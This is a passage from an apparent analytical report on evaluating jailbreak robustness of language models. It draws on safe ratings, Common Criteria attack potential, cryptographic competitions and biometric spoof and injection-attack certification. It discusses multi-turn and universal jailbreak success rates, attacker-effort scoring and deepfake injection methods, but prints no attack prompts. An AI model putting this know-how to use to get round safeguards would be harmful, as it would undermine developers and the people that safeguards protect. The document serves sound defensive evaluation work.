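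Making more attempts is also different from continuing a conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports single-message success rates of 2.19% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. The two models looked almost equally robust on that test, but in conversations of several turns the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%, more than twice as high for GPT-5.4 as for Claude. Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models became less successful over several turns, so no single multiplier would convert one rate into the other.

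An attacker may also need many successes instead of one. OpenAI argues in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn required its own jailbreak, the effort needed would grow exponentially. Whether it does depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose each turn has a 90% chance of success and the attack needs 50 turns. An attacker who can retry needs about 56 attempts on average. If any refusal ends the run, only about one run in 190 will finish. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore report the success rate per turn and show that refusals lead to bans or lost progress.

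### Forecasting rare outputs

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. A tester with access to these probabilities can work out how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use this method to predict failures that would almost never appear in a small test.

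One way to estimate how the highest probability of a harmful output grows with the number of prompts is to calculate that probability for each prompt in a sample and fit a curve to the highest values. The curve has the same form as the power law for repeated attempts. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, it would be about 2.9 at a million prompts, and the worst prompt would produce the harmful output about once in 780 tries.

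Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled, and about 86% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the example, an error of that size would put the true figure anywhere between one in 78 and one in 7,800. Forecasts this accurate can show a developer that a failure never seen in testing will probably occur after release. They are less useful for checking a model against a strict numerical limit, because a forecast would have to be no more than a tenth of the limit to leave a reasonable margin, and about one in seven forecasts would be off by more than a factor of ten.

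The method also requires prompts like those the model will receive in use. It can forecast what happens when a million ordinary users each enter a prompt, but not what happens when an attacker searches for the worst prompt, because the attacker isn't sampling from the same distribution.

### When future attacks differ from the sample

All of these calculations assume that future attacks resemble the sampled ones. Littlewood and Strigini likewise require that test cases for ordinary software be statistically representative of the inputs it receives in use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

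The same model can have very different failure rates depending on how attackers choose their attacks, as FAR.AI's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro show. Of the random attacks, 1.8% were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46.2% of the expert-chosen ones. If one future attack in ten were as well chosen as the expert's and the rest were random, the overall rate would be 6.2%. If somebody published a working attack and everyone copied it, nearly every attack would be a universal jailbreak.

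Changes by the developer can also invalidate an estimate. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with the model's reasoning mode on.

With a reliable judge, 1,000 failed attacks can support the claim that at most 0.3% of attacks drawn at random from a given pool work against a given version of the model. That limit doesn't apply to the share of attackers who will succeed, because attackers choose their attacks and copy the ones that work. An acceptance criterion based on failed attacks should therefore name the pool, the rule for choosing attacks from it, the model's version and settings, and the judge's miss rate.

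## How safes, security products and ciphers are accepted

Safe testers measure how long two skilled people with a fixed list of tools need to open a safe, rather than estimate what share of burglars will get in. The buyer then decides whether that time is long enough. Evaluators of security products and designers of ciphers also rate security by the effort an attack takes. All three groups have had decades to work out what to do when somebody finds a better attack.

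### Safes and net working time

UL 687, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), is the main American standard for such safes. It lists ten classes, most with names that describe the attack. A TL-15 or TL-30 safe resists tools, a TRTL-30 safe resists torches as well, and a TXTL-60X6 safe also resists explosives. The number right after the hyphen is the length of the test in minutes. For classes ending in X6, testers may attack the body of the safe as well as the door and front face.

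*A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the manufacturer American Security, describes the test. Two testers receive the drawings and engineering specifications and can examine the safe beforehand. For a TL-15 rating, the tools they may use include picking tools, hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet and drills of up to half an inch. For TL-30, they may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of 6 square inches, which is about 2¾ inches across and too small for most people's hands.

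The clock measures net working time, which is the time a tool is in use, so five minutes on the clock can easily take ten in reality. The testers can stop it to change tools, and they have about 20 minutes to plan the attack, according to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*. A burglar who lacks the drawings and cannot stop to think will usually need longer than the rated time.

A TL-30 safe is rated to resist attack for thirty minutes. AmSec's *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog* gives the wording of its UL label as "a moderate degree of protection" against common hand tools. Thirty minutes is ample if an alarm brings a guard in ten, but offers little protection if the building is empty all weekend. Many insurers require a TL rating before they will cover a jeweller's stock, so the companies that choose the acceptance criterion also pay when it is too low.

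The European standard EN 1143-1, whose text Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) adopts unchanged, combines time and tools in a single score. Each tool has a coefficient, which is higher for more powerful tools, and a basic value, a fixed number of points for bringing the tool at all. The score in resistance units is

Σ (minutes of use × coefficient) + Σ (basic values)

Suppose the testers use a drill with a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of zero for 10 minutes, then a cutter with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20 for 4 minutes. The attack scores 50 + 40 + 20 = 110 units. The attack with the lowest score determines the safe's grade. Under UL 687, the buyer gets the tool list and the minutes separately, which makes products less convenient to compare but makes it easier to see when a new tool has made the rating out of date.

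ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) covers doors, windows, walls and similar products. It defines a threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. The current test simulates a spontaneous mob with hand tools. ASTM does not offer the test as proof that a system can never be breached. Every part of the specimen must reach the rated level. The result applies only to the system as tested, and any design change requires a new test.

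Retesting deals with changes to the product, but tools change too. According to UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the 2011 edition of UL 687 is still current, and the 2020 revision only updated the title page. If burglars start using a tool that isn't on the list, a TL-30 safe keeps its label, but the label becomes less informative. This has been tolerable because burglary tools improve slowly and each burglar still has to carry one to the safe.

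### Security products and attack potential

The Common Criteria are international rules for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. The developer chooses how strong an attacker the product should resist, an evaluator plays that attacker, and a certification body checks the evaluator's work. At the lowest levels, the evaluator searches only public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether they can be exploited. At higher levels, the evaluator also studies the design documents.

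Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) explains how to score each attack that succeeds. The total is the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
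| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity for access | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

| Total | Attack potential | Highest level a product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
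| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

One successful attack is enough to fail a product. If a developer applies for level 5 and the evaluator finds an attack worth 21 points, the product fails, although it might have passed at level 4.

The methodology includes a worked example of a terminal that asks for a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 are forbidden. In the worst case the user chooses four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after removing the 14 forbidden runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses in each five-minute period, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

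Forty-two hours is less than a week, which scores 1. A layman can carry out the attack with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so those factors add no points. The methodology's total of 1 assumes unlimited access to the terminal. An evaluator who rated access as easy would get 2, and one who noticed that 42 hours is longer than the single day allowed for "easy" would get 5. The mechanism fails at every level with any of these totals, but a four-point disagreement could decide the outcome for a mechanism near a boundary.

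Common Criteria acknowledges that the point values have no mathematical proof behind them and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Adding points for unlike factors also hides differences that matter. An attack that takes a layman six months with standard equipment scores 17, and so does one that takes an expert one day but requires critical design information (6 points for the expertise and 11 for the information). If the information leaks, the second attack drops to 6 points, while the first still takes six months. An evaluator of a learned model who follows Kerckhoffs's principle should therefore give no points for knowledge of the design.

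Scores also fall as attackers learn, so a score is hard to interpret without a date. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) examines a similar scale from the car industry and finds that changes in public knowledge can move the points for time and expertise by up to 16. A 16-point fall could change an attack's feasibility rating from very low (25 points) to high (9 points).

Common Criteria evaluations are slow and expensive, and *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) points out that a vendor may hesitate to make a certified product more secure because any change breaks the certification. Under the EU's version of the scheme, handling newly found vulnerabilities is part of maintaining a certificate.

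### Scoring attacks on learned models

Evaluators already use attack potential to score attacks on biometric devices, but few people have tried to score attacks on other learned models. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars and the software that processes their images, uses the car industry's scale. It assigns points for knowledge according to whether each study's threat model gives the attacker full, partial or no knowledge of the system. It leaves out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit hardware features, which the researchers thought distorted the factor's meaning. But time carries more points than any other factor, and without it an attack that takes an afternoon can get the same score as one that takes six months.

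The Common Criteria table is easy to apply to jailbreaks, at least roughly. The following scores are for an attacker who has only public information.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert invents a jailbreak in seven hours | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| An expert spends three months developing an automated attack | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
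| A layman downloads and runs that automated attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By this measure, a model that an expert can break in seven hours fails at every level. The scale is also too coarse to show much of developers' progress. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes for one biological jailbreak and more than seven hours for another, but both score zero for time. A useful scale for chatbots would need several steps below one day.

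The last two rows describe the same attack before and after publication. Its score falls from 24 points to 1, although the model has not changed. Common Criteria allows for cases in which other people create and distribute tools that need little expertise, but each total reflects only one situation.

The smartcard version of the scoring handles this better because it gives separate points for identifying an attack and for exploiting it once somebody else has worked it out. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) interprets the general method for these products, drawing on the experience of evaluators and the industry. For a chatbot, the exploitation score would measure how much protection is left after a jailbreak appears on a forum.

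Other parts of the smartcard method fit software badly. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices. The slides in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) list the difficulties: smartcards are hard to update while connected devices get frequent patches, remote attacks matter more than physical ones, and an attack that scales to many devices is catastrophic. The slides also include AI agents that search for vulnerabilities as a new topic.

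O'Donoghue also describes an attack on the protected part of a phone's processor that combined four vulnerabilities. Each scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, but the attacker needed all four. Some jailbreaks likewise have to get past an input filter, the model's own training and an output filter. Scoring each step separately would underrate the defence, but adding the scores would overrate it if a single trick worked at every step.

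The right pass mark depends partly on the attacker's other options. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) observes that a reasonable attacker will probably prefer a different attack if it takes less effort. If someone can get the same harmful help from an unprotected model with downloadable weights, raising the effort needed to jailbreak a commercial chatbot from 20 points to 25 may prevent very little harm. The pass mark would have to rise again if the easier route disappeared.

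### Ciphers and public competitions

A cipher's designers publish its full specification and let anyone attack it by any method for as long as they like. They also state how much work an attack should take. An attack that needs less work counts against the cipher even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

NIST chose its current post-quantum standards through several rounds of public review. It had asked for replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic, because a large quantum computer could break both. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences between April 2018 and September 2025. The agency published the first finished standards in 2024.

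Cryptographers have two kinds of evidence besides failed attacks. One is a **proof by reduction**, which shows that anyone who could break the cipher could use that method to solve a particular mathematical problem. The cipher is then about as hard to break as the problem is to solve, so a new cipher can benefit from earlier work on the problem. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that people have studied factoring, the problem behind RSA, for about 350 years. But a reduction does not prove that the problem is hard, and Bellovin writes that RSA is only "(probably)" based on factoring.

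The other is a **security margin**. The cipher AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten similar rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on seven rounds, which had stood since 2013. The improved attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The three remaining rounds are the margin against this attack. If a later attack reached eight or nine rounds, users would have a warning before anyone broke all ten.

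A cryptographic scheme can survive years of public attack and still have a fatal weakness. SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, was built on maps between elliptic curves. Its basic method dated from 2011, and NIST advanced it to a fourth round of study in July 2022. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security setting in about an hour on a single processor core.

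SIKE's users had to publish extra information about points on the curves, and Castryck and Decru used it to reconstruct the secret map. The general problem of finding such maps remained hard, but SIKE depended on an easier version of it. The attack also relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The mathematics needed to break SIKE was therefore older than SIKE, but for eleven years nobody who knew it had applied it to the cipher. How long a design has survived is less informative than who examined it and which branches of mathematics they tried.

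In July 2026, an attack also weakened the signature scheme HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which the same Claude model discovered. The model took about 60 hours to develop and check it. According to estimates in The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduces the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations for HAWK-256, and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512.

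HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement of an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which is still impractical. Qtonic Quantum points out that they had known of the attack since June. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. No deployed system used it, so the withdrawal did users no harm. Developers of learned models would find this standard hard to meet, since they routinely keep selling models even after somebody has demonstrated a working jailbreak.

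### The response to the 2026 lattice results

A more serious case arose in November 2026. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some problems about them seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make them efficient. On November 16, Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of results that included a new quantum attack on problems of this kind. Two weeks later the cryptographers published the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) statement *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

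The attack is asymptotic, meaning that its advantage appears only as the lattices grow. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²), where n measures the size of the lattice's structured components. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴, so the new one is useless. At n = 8,192, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2²⁷⁰⁴, so the new one is far faster, but neither is feasible.

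ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. CIRG found that even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is far more than the best earlier attacks need. The group expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the number of operations needed at the sizes people use.

The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer. It also advised users to choose the highest security level their application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. It urged NIST to standardise more kinds of scheme, even if they are less efficient.

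Other advice differed mainly in its urgency. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a cryptographer at the security firm Trail of Bits told existing users to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hasty change of keys was a greater risk than the attack. Britain's cybersecurity agency recommended keeping to existing timetables, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). NIST (2026) assessed the results, remained confident in its standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition.

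One reason for the haste was separate discoveries about cryptography already in use, which AI companies had disclosed to the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discoveries, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move immediately. Eight technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Bellovin stresses in SMBlog that the NSA, unlike most people, has to protect some secrets for 75 years or more from adversaries who record messages now to decrypt later.

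The experts could answer quickly because the standards have exact parameters, and for those parameters the experts could estimate how much work the attack would take. So they could accept that the attack was real without having to withdraw the standards.

The panel also considered failed attacks. Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG took this as meaningful evidence for the lattices' security. It asked AI companies to report what they try, which systems resist and how much effort they spend on each. Developers who test safeguards could publish the same information.

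### What carries over to learned models

Giving testers full knowledge of the design is the easiest of these practices to apply to learned models. Safe testers get the drawings, evaluators at the higher Common Criteria levels get the design documents, and cryptographers get the whole design. A developer who doesn't want to publish a filter's design can still show it to testers under a confidentiality agreement. An approval based on tests done without that knowledge should lapse if the design leaks.

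**A rating in attacker effort** can also be applied to a learned model, but it means something different because a successful attack can be copied. After one burglar opens a TL-30 safe, the next burglar still needs the tools and about half an hour to open another. But if one person spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else needs only a few minutes. The rating therefore mainly measures how long the model is likely to last before its first break, and a developer needs a separate estimate of what happens afterwards.

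That estimate depends on detection and repair, which correspond to the guard who answers a safe's alarm. Suppose an expert needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak, but the developer blocks accounts after two hours of suspicious requests. The expert then needs at least 15 accounts. If someone publishes the jailbreak and the developer takes three days to block it, anyone can use it during that time. An acceptance criterion could set a minimum effort for the first break and a maximum time for repair. Such a criterion makes sense only if the developer runs the model on its own computers and monitors its use.

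Certificates need dates because attacks improve. ASTM requires a new test after any design change, which would be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot whose safeguards change daily. Applied strictly, the rule would also give developers an incentive to leave known weaknesses unfixed, as Common Criteria vendors already have.

A shorter test could make frequent retesting affordable. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard that sets the length of the evaluation in advance, defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task needs. A chatbot might keep its certificate after a small update if the developer reruns all earlier successful attacks and a skilled team then fails to find a new one within, say, 40 hours. A new model would need the full evaluation. The 40-hour test would miss attacks that take longer to find,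 so the certificate should still expire after a few months.

**Planned replacement** may be the most useful idea to borrow from cryptography. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. A company that relies on a chatbot could arrange in advance to switch to another model, add a filter or turn off a dangerous function. It should rehearse the switch, because cryptographic transitions have often been slow. The NSA urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, and in 2015 it told those who still hadn't moved that they no longer needed to.

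Replacing a model doesn't work once people have downloaded its weights. The developer can release a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one, much as an adversary keeps recorded messages to decrypt later. Developers deciding whether to release weights therefore have to allow for attacks that people will discover years afterwards.

The panel's advice to combine schemes with different foundations is harder to follow with language models. A well-designed combination of two ciphers stays secure unless an attacker breaks both, and progress against one may not help against the other. But two filters trained on similar examples may miss the same disguised request. A developer who wants credit for two safeguards should test whether attacks that beat one also tend to beat the other.

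### The lack of a compact specification

Cryptographers can describe AES completely in a few pages, so everyone attacks the same cipher and a result from 2013 is still relevant in 2026. A learned model consists of billions of numbers that nobody designed individually, and no formal statement defines what it should refuse. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Security of AI-Systems* warns that software testing methods do not apply directly to AI systems and that ordinary IT security methods are not enough by themselves.

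Without a specification, there is also no obvious way to measure a security margin. The nearest equivalent to attacking seven rounds of AES would be to attack a chatbot with some of its safeguards switched off. If testers can't break it with one filter missing, that is some reason to think the complete system has a margin. But a chatbot's safeguards work in different ways, so a method that fails against the first might still defeat the rest. This is less of a problem with AES because its rounds are nearly identical, which makes progress through seven of them evidence about the eighth.

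Models also do not stay in use long enough to build up a record like that of AES. SIKE's weakness became known after eleven years and HAWK's after about four, whereas developers often replace a chatbot within months. A long record of failed attacks can more reasonably count in favour of a *method* of defence, provided its description is short and exact enough for outsiders to attack the method. CaMeL's method of separating an agent's plan from the documents it reads could build up such a record, but a filter that its developer retrains every few weeks could not, because each retraining produces a different filter even if the name stays the same.

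## Certification of biometric spoof detectors

Laboratories already certify biometric spoof detectors, which today are usually learned classifiers, against deliberate attackers. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face has to compare the face with a stored one, and its spoof detector has to judge whether a living person is in front of the camera. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, quotes a maxim from 2001: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." People leave fingerprints on whatever they touch and post their faces online, so a biometric system can't depend on keeping either secret.

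### Presentation attacks and species

In a presentation attack, someone presents the sensor with an object meant to mislead it, called an attack instrument, such as a printed photograph, a gelatin finger or a phone playing a recorded voice. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), groups these instruments into species. Instruments of one species are made the same way and differ only in the person they imitate. For example, 15 gelatin fingers cast from 15 people's prints belong to one species, and fingers made with a different gelatin recipe belong to another.

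Laboratories need the grouping because they can draw a fair sample of people but not of species of fake. If a laboratory measures how often a system confuses two strangers, a new group of volunteers should give about the same error rate. Results for fake fingers depend on the material and its age, thickness, moisture and temperature. ISO/IEC estimates that current materials alone could easily make tens of thousands of species. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the error rates still wouldn't apply to the next set of new materials.

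Laboratories therefore calculate a separate error rate for each species. The standard defines three main measures:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the detector mistakes for a live person.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people that the detector mistakes for attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks with one species that the whole system accepts. To succeed, a fake has to get past the detector and also match the victim.

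The evaluator summarises a product's resistance to attacks of a given difficulty by reporting the rate for the most successful species at that difficulty, instead of the average.

### The FIDO Alliance's test

The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a login confirmed on the user's own device. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, sets the rules for certifying both remote face checks, which compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and the biometric components of login devices. Only FIDO-accredited laboratories may carry out the tests.

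FIDO reduces the attack-potential scoring used for security products to three levels. An attack belongs to a higher level if any one factor, such as time or expertise, reaches that level.

| Level | Time and expertise | Face | Fingerprint | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to a day, layman | printed photo, photo on a screen, cheap deepfake from one photo | printed fingerprint | recording of any words |
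| B | up to a week, proficient | paper mask, video on a screen, cheap deepfake from several photos or a video | gelatin or silicone cast | recording of the passphrase, cheap voice synthesiser |
| C | more than a week, expert | silicone mask, sophisticated deepfake | high-resolution 3D-printed finger | sophisticated voice synthesiser |

The laboratory tests only Levels A and B, in five steps:

1. It chooses six Level A species and eight Level B species, which FIDO must approve. Four of the Level B species have to suit the product's particular technology.
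2. It gives the vendor the recipes, materials and procedures well before the test.
3. It enrols 15 volunteers and makes one instrument per volunteer for each species, or 210 in all.
4. It checks that the instruments are good imitations, for instance by using them to fool a similar system that has no spoof detector.
5. It makes ten attempts with each instrument, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total.

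Checking the instruments serves the same purpose as confirming that a planted weakness exists before testing an attack generator, because a badly made fake finger would fail against any system.

The vendor fixes the product's sensitivity before testing starts. At that setting, the laboratory also measures how often the product rejects rightful users. The limit is 5% or 7%, depending on the certificate. Without this limit, a vendor could pass the spoof test with a product that rejects nearly everyone.

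### The thresholds of 15% and 7%

A login component earns the lower grade if it accepts at most 15% of the attacks of each species, or 22 out of 150. For the higher grade, the limit is 7%, or 10 out of 150. A remote face check must meet the 7% limit for each species and accept no more than 4% of all attacks, or 84 out of 2,100.

Suppose a face check accepts 2 of the 150 attacks with each of 13 species, but 50 of the 150 attacks with paper masks. It accepts 76 of the 2,100 attacks overall, or 3.6%, which is within the overall limit. However, it accepts one paper mask in three, so it fails both the 7% limit and the 15% limit. An attacker who discovered this weakness would use only paper masks, so the low overall rate would give no protection.

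ISO/IEC gives a more extreme example with ten species. One system detects every attack with nine species and none with the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of the attacks with each species. In a security analysis the first system is worse, because an attacker who finds the tenth species can defeat it every time. It would be better only if attackers were somehow prevented from using that species.

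The overall limit of 4% rejects products that are mediocre against every species of attack. If a face check accepted 8 of 150 attacks with each species, every rate would be 5.3%, within the 7% limit for a single species, but the total of 112 accepted attacks would exceed the overall limit.

A 7% error rate is much higher than biometric systems allow for accidental matches. For its stricter login certificates, FIDO requires that a product accept fewer than one stranger in 10,000. An attacker whose fake works 7% of the time is 700 times as likely to be accepted as a stranger at that limit who tries their own finger. Attackers may also get several tries. Remote face checks may allow up to five transactions, and if these were independent, a species with a 7% rate would get through at least once 30% of the time, and one with a 15% rate 56% of the time. To attack a login device, however, the attacker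 also needs the device and a usable copy of the owner's fingerprint, face or voice.

The test also uses few enough attempts that chance can affect the result. If a product's true rate were 5% for every species and all attempts were independent, it would meet all fourteen 7% limits about 14% of the time. With a true rate of 3%, it would meet them about 92% of the time. For this reason, the FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limits.

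Good results are uncertain too. If a species fails in all 150 attempts and the attempts are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 2% on its true success rate. But the laboratory makes ten attempts with each of 15 instruments, and attempts with the same fake finger are hardly independent. In the extreme case, where each instrument either always works or never does, the laboratory has only 15 independent results, and the upper bound is about 18%.

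### How the rules have changed

A FIDO draft from January 2018 was much more lenient. It required a rate below 20% for five of the six Level A species and three of the four Level B species, but allowed any rate below 50% for the remaining species at each level. FIDO introduced the 7% limit in 2020. In 2021 it added the grade with a 15% limit, raised the number of Level B species from six to eight, and reduced the number of volunteers from 25 to 15.

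In August 2023, FIDO added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. The laboratory plays the video on a screen in front of the camera. The attack counts as Level A if a cheap, readily available tool can make the video from a single photograph, because a layman can copy a photograph from social media and make the video in a day. Level B includes videos that such tools make from several photographs or from existing footage. The description of Level C still mentions animating a flat photograph with "sophisticated computer vision", although this now takes far less skill than it once did.

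The FIDO Alliance expects an attack's level to change as knowledge of the attack spreads. But it can add a new attack to its rules only after somebody has recognised it. A face system certified in 2022 could have passed without being tested on deepfakes, and its certificate would not show how well it handles them. A buyer should therefore check which version of the rules the laboratory used.

### Injection attacks

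In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recording or a deepfake directly into the software, which treats it as live video. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a proposal for an international standard on these attacks, distinguishes the injection method from the attack instrument, which is the false data being injected.

On a computer, the method may be a virtual camera, a program that other software recognizes as a webcam. On a phone, the attacker may have to remove the operating system's restrictions and intercept the app's requests to the camera, which takes more expertise. The instrument can be a genuine video of the victim, a deepfake prepared in advance, a live deepfake that follows the attacker's movements, or a fully synthetic face.

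ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor, so a product can pass its tests and still be open to injection. Even if a detector catches a deepfake shown on a screen, it may miss the same deepfake when injected, because it might be recognising the screen's glare or pixel pattern, which an injected file lacks.

Some defences work against the injection method, for example by detecting virtual cameras or using cryptography to protect the data on its way from the camera. Others work against the instrument, for example by looking for unnatural blur around the mouth, or by shining coloured lights on the user's face in a random order and checking the reflections. A recorded video can't respond to a random challenge, but a live deepfake may be able to follow an instruction such as turning the head. The proposal recommends both kinds of defence, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Schuckers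 points out that a challenge can help against both presentation and injection attacks, but evaluators have to test it separately with physical and digital attacks.

The proposal also sorts deepfake videos into species by the software used to make them. An attack type combines a species with an injection method, so five methods and eight species would give 40 types to test.

Injection attacks are a growing worry because they are easy to repeat. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories says the first injection attack is probably slightly harder than a presentation attack, but injection attacks scale in a way presentation attacks do not. Online communities share instructions, and one has 45,000 users.

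Version 4.1 of FIDO's rules covers injection only for remote face checks. The vendor must document its protections, and the laboratory verifies the documents without attacking the product, so a vendor could meet this requirement with protections that don't work. Allgrove argues that tests should reflect real attacks and go beyond a "desk-based review". He also said in February 2026 that FIDO had added injection requirements for login components, but version 4.1 has no such requirements.

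CEN/TS 18099 is the only specification for injection tests in current use, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The European standards body published it in November 2024 as *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

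The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, builds on the European one and is unfinished. ISO/IEC circulated the first working draft in April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The standard's status page still lists a working draft, with the comment period closed. Biometric Update reports that publication is planned for 2027, while Allgrove estimated in February 2026 that it would take almost two more years. ISO/IEC has also registered a separate project on testing deepfake detectors.

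Regulators have begun setting requirements before the international standard is in place. Under EU rules, companies that provide qualified trust services, such as legally recognised electronic signatures, face an end-2026 deadline for testing against both presentation and injection attacks, according to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The "Extended" level of identity proofing requires both a high-level injection certificate and an assessment of presentation attack detection, according to Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes*. In the United States, NIST's latest digital identity guidelines also include requirements for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

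### Species that the detector has never seen

FIDO's laboratories give vendors the recipes for the test fakes in advance, so a vendor can make the same fakes and train the detector on them. A pass is therefore good evidence that the detector handles the 14 species of fake in the test, but weak evidence that it would recognise a fake made in a new way.

Researchers can test how well a detector handles unfamiliar spoof materials with a leave-one-out experiment. If they have fake fingers in 12 materials, they train the detector on 11 and test it on the twelfth, then repeat until they have left out each material once. The experiment has the same strengths and limits as the held-out tests of image classifiers used to measure Unforeseen Attack Robustness, and in both, the worst result matters more than the average.

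Competitions apply a similar idea to detectors from many teams. LivDet, a series of open contests in liveness detection, began in 2009. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) reports that in the contests for complete fingerprint systems, the organisers tell competitors about some species and withhold others. In 2017 they also kept some fakes from 3D-printed moulds secret. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) reports that competitors in the 2021 face contest received at least two samples of most species, but none of the high-quality 3D masks or video replays.

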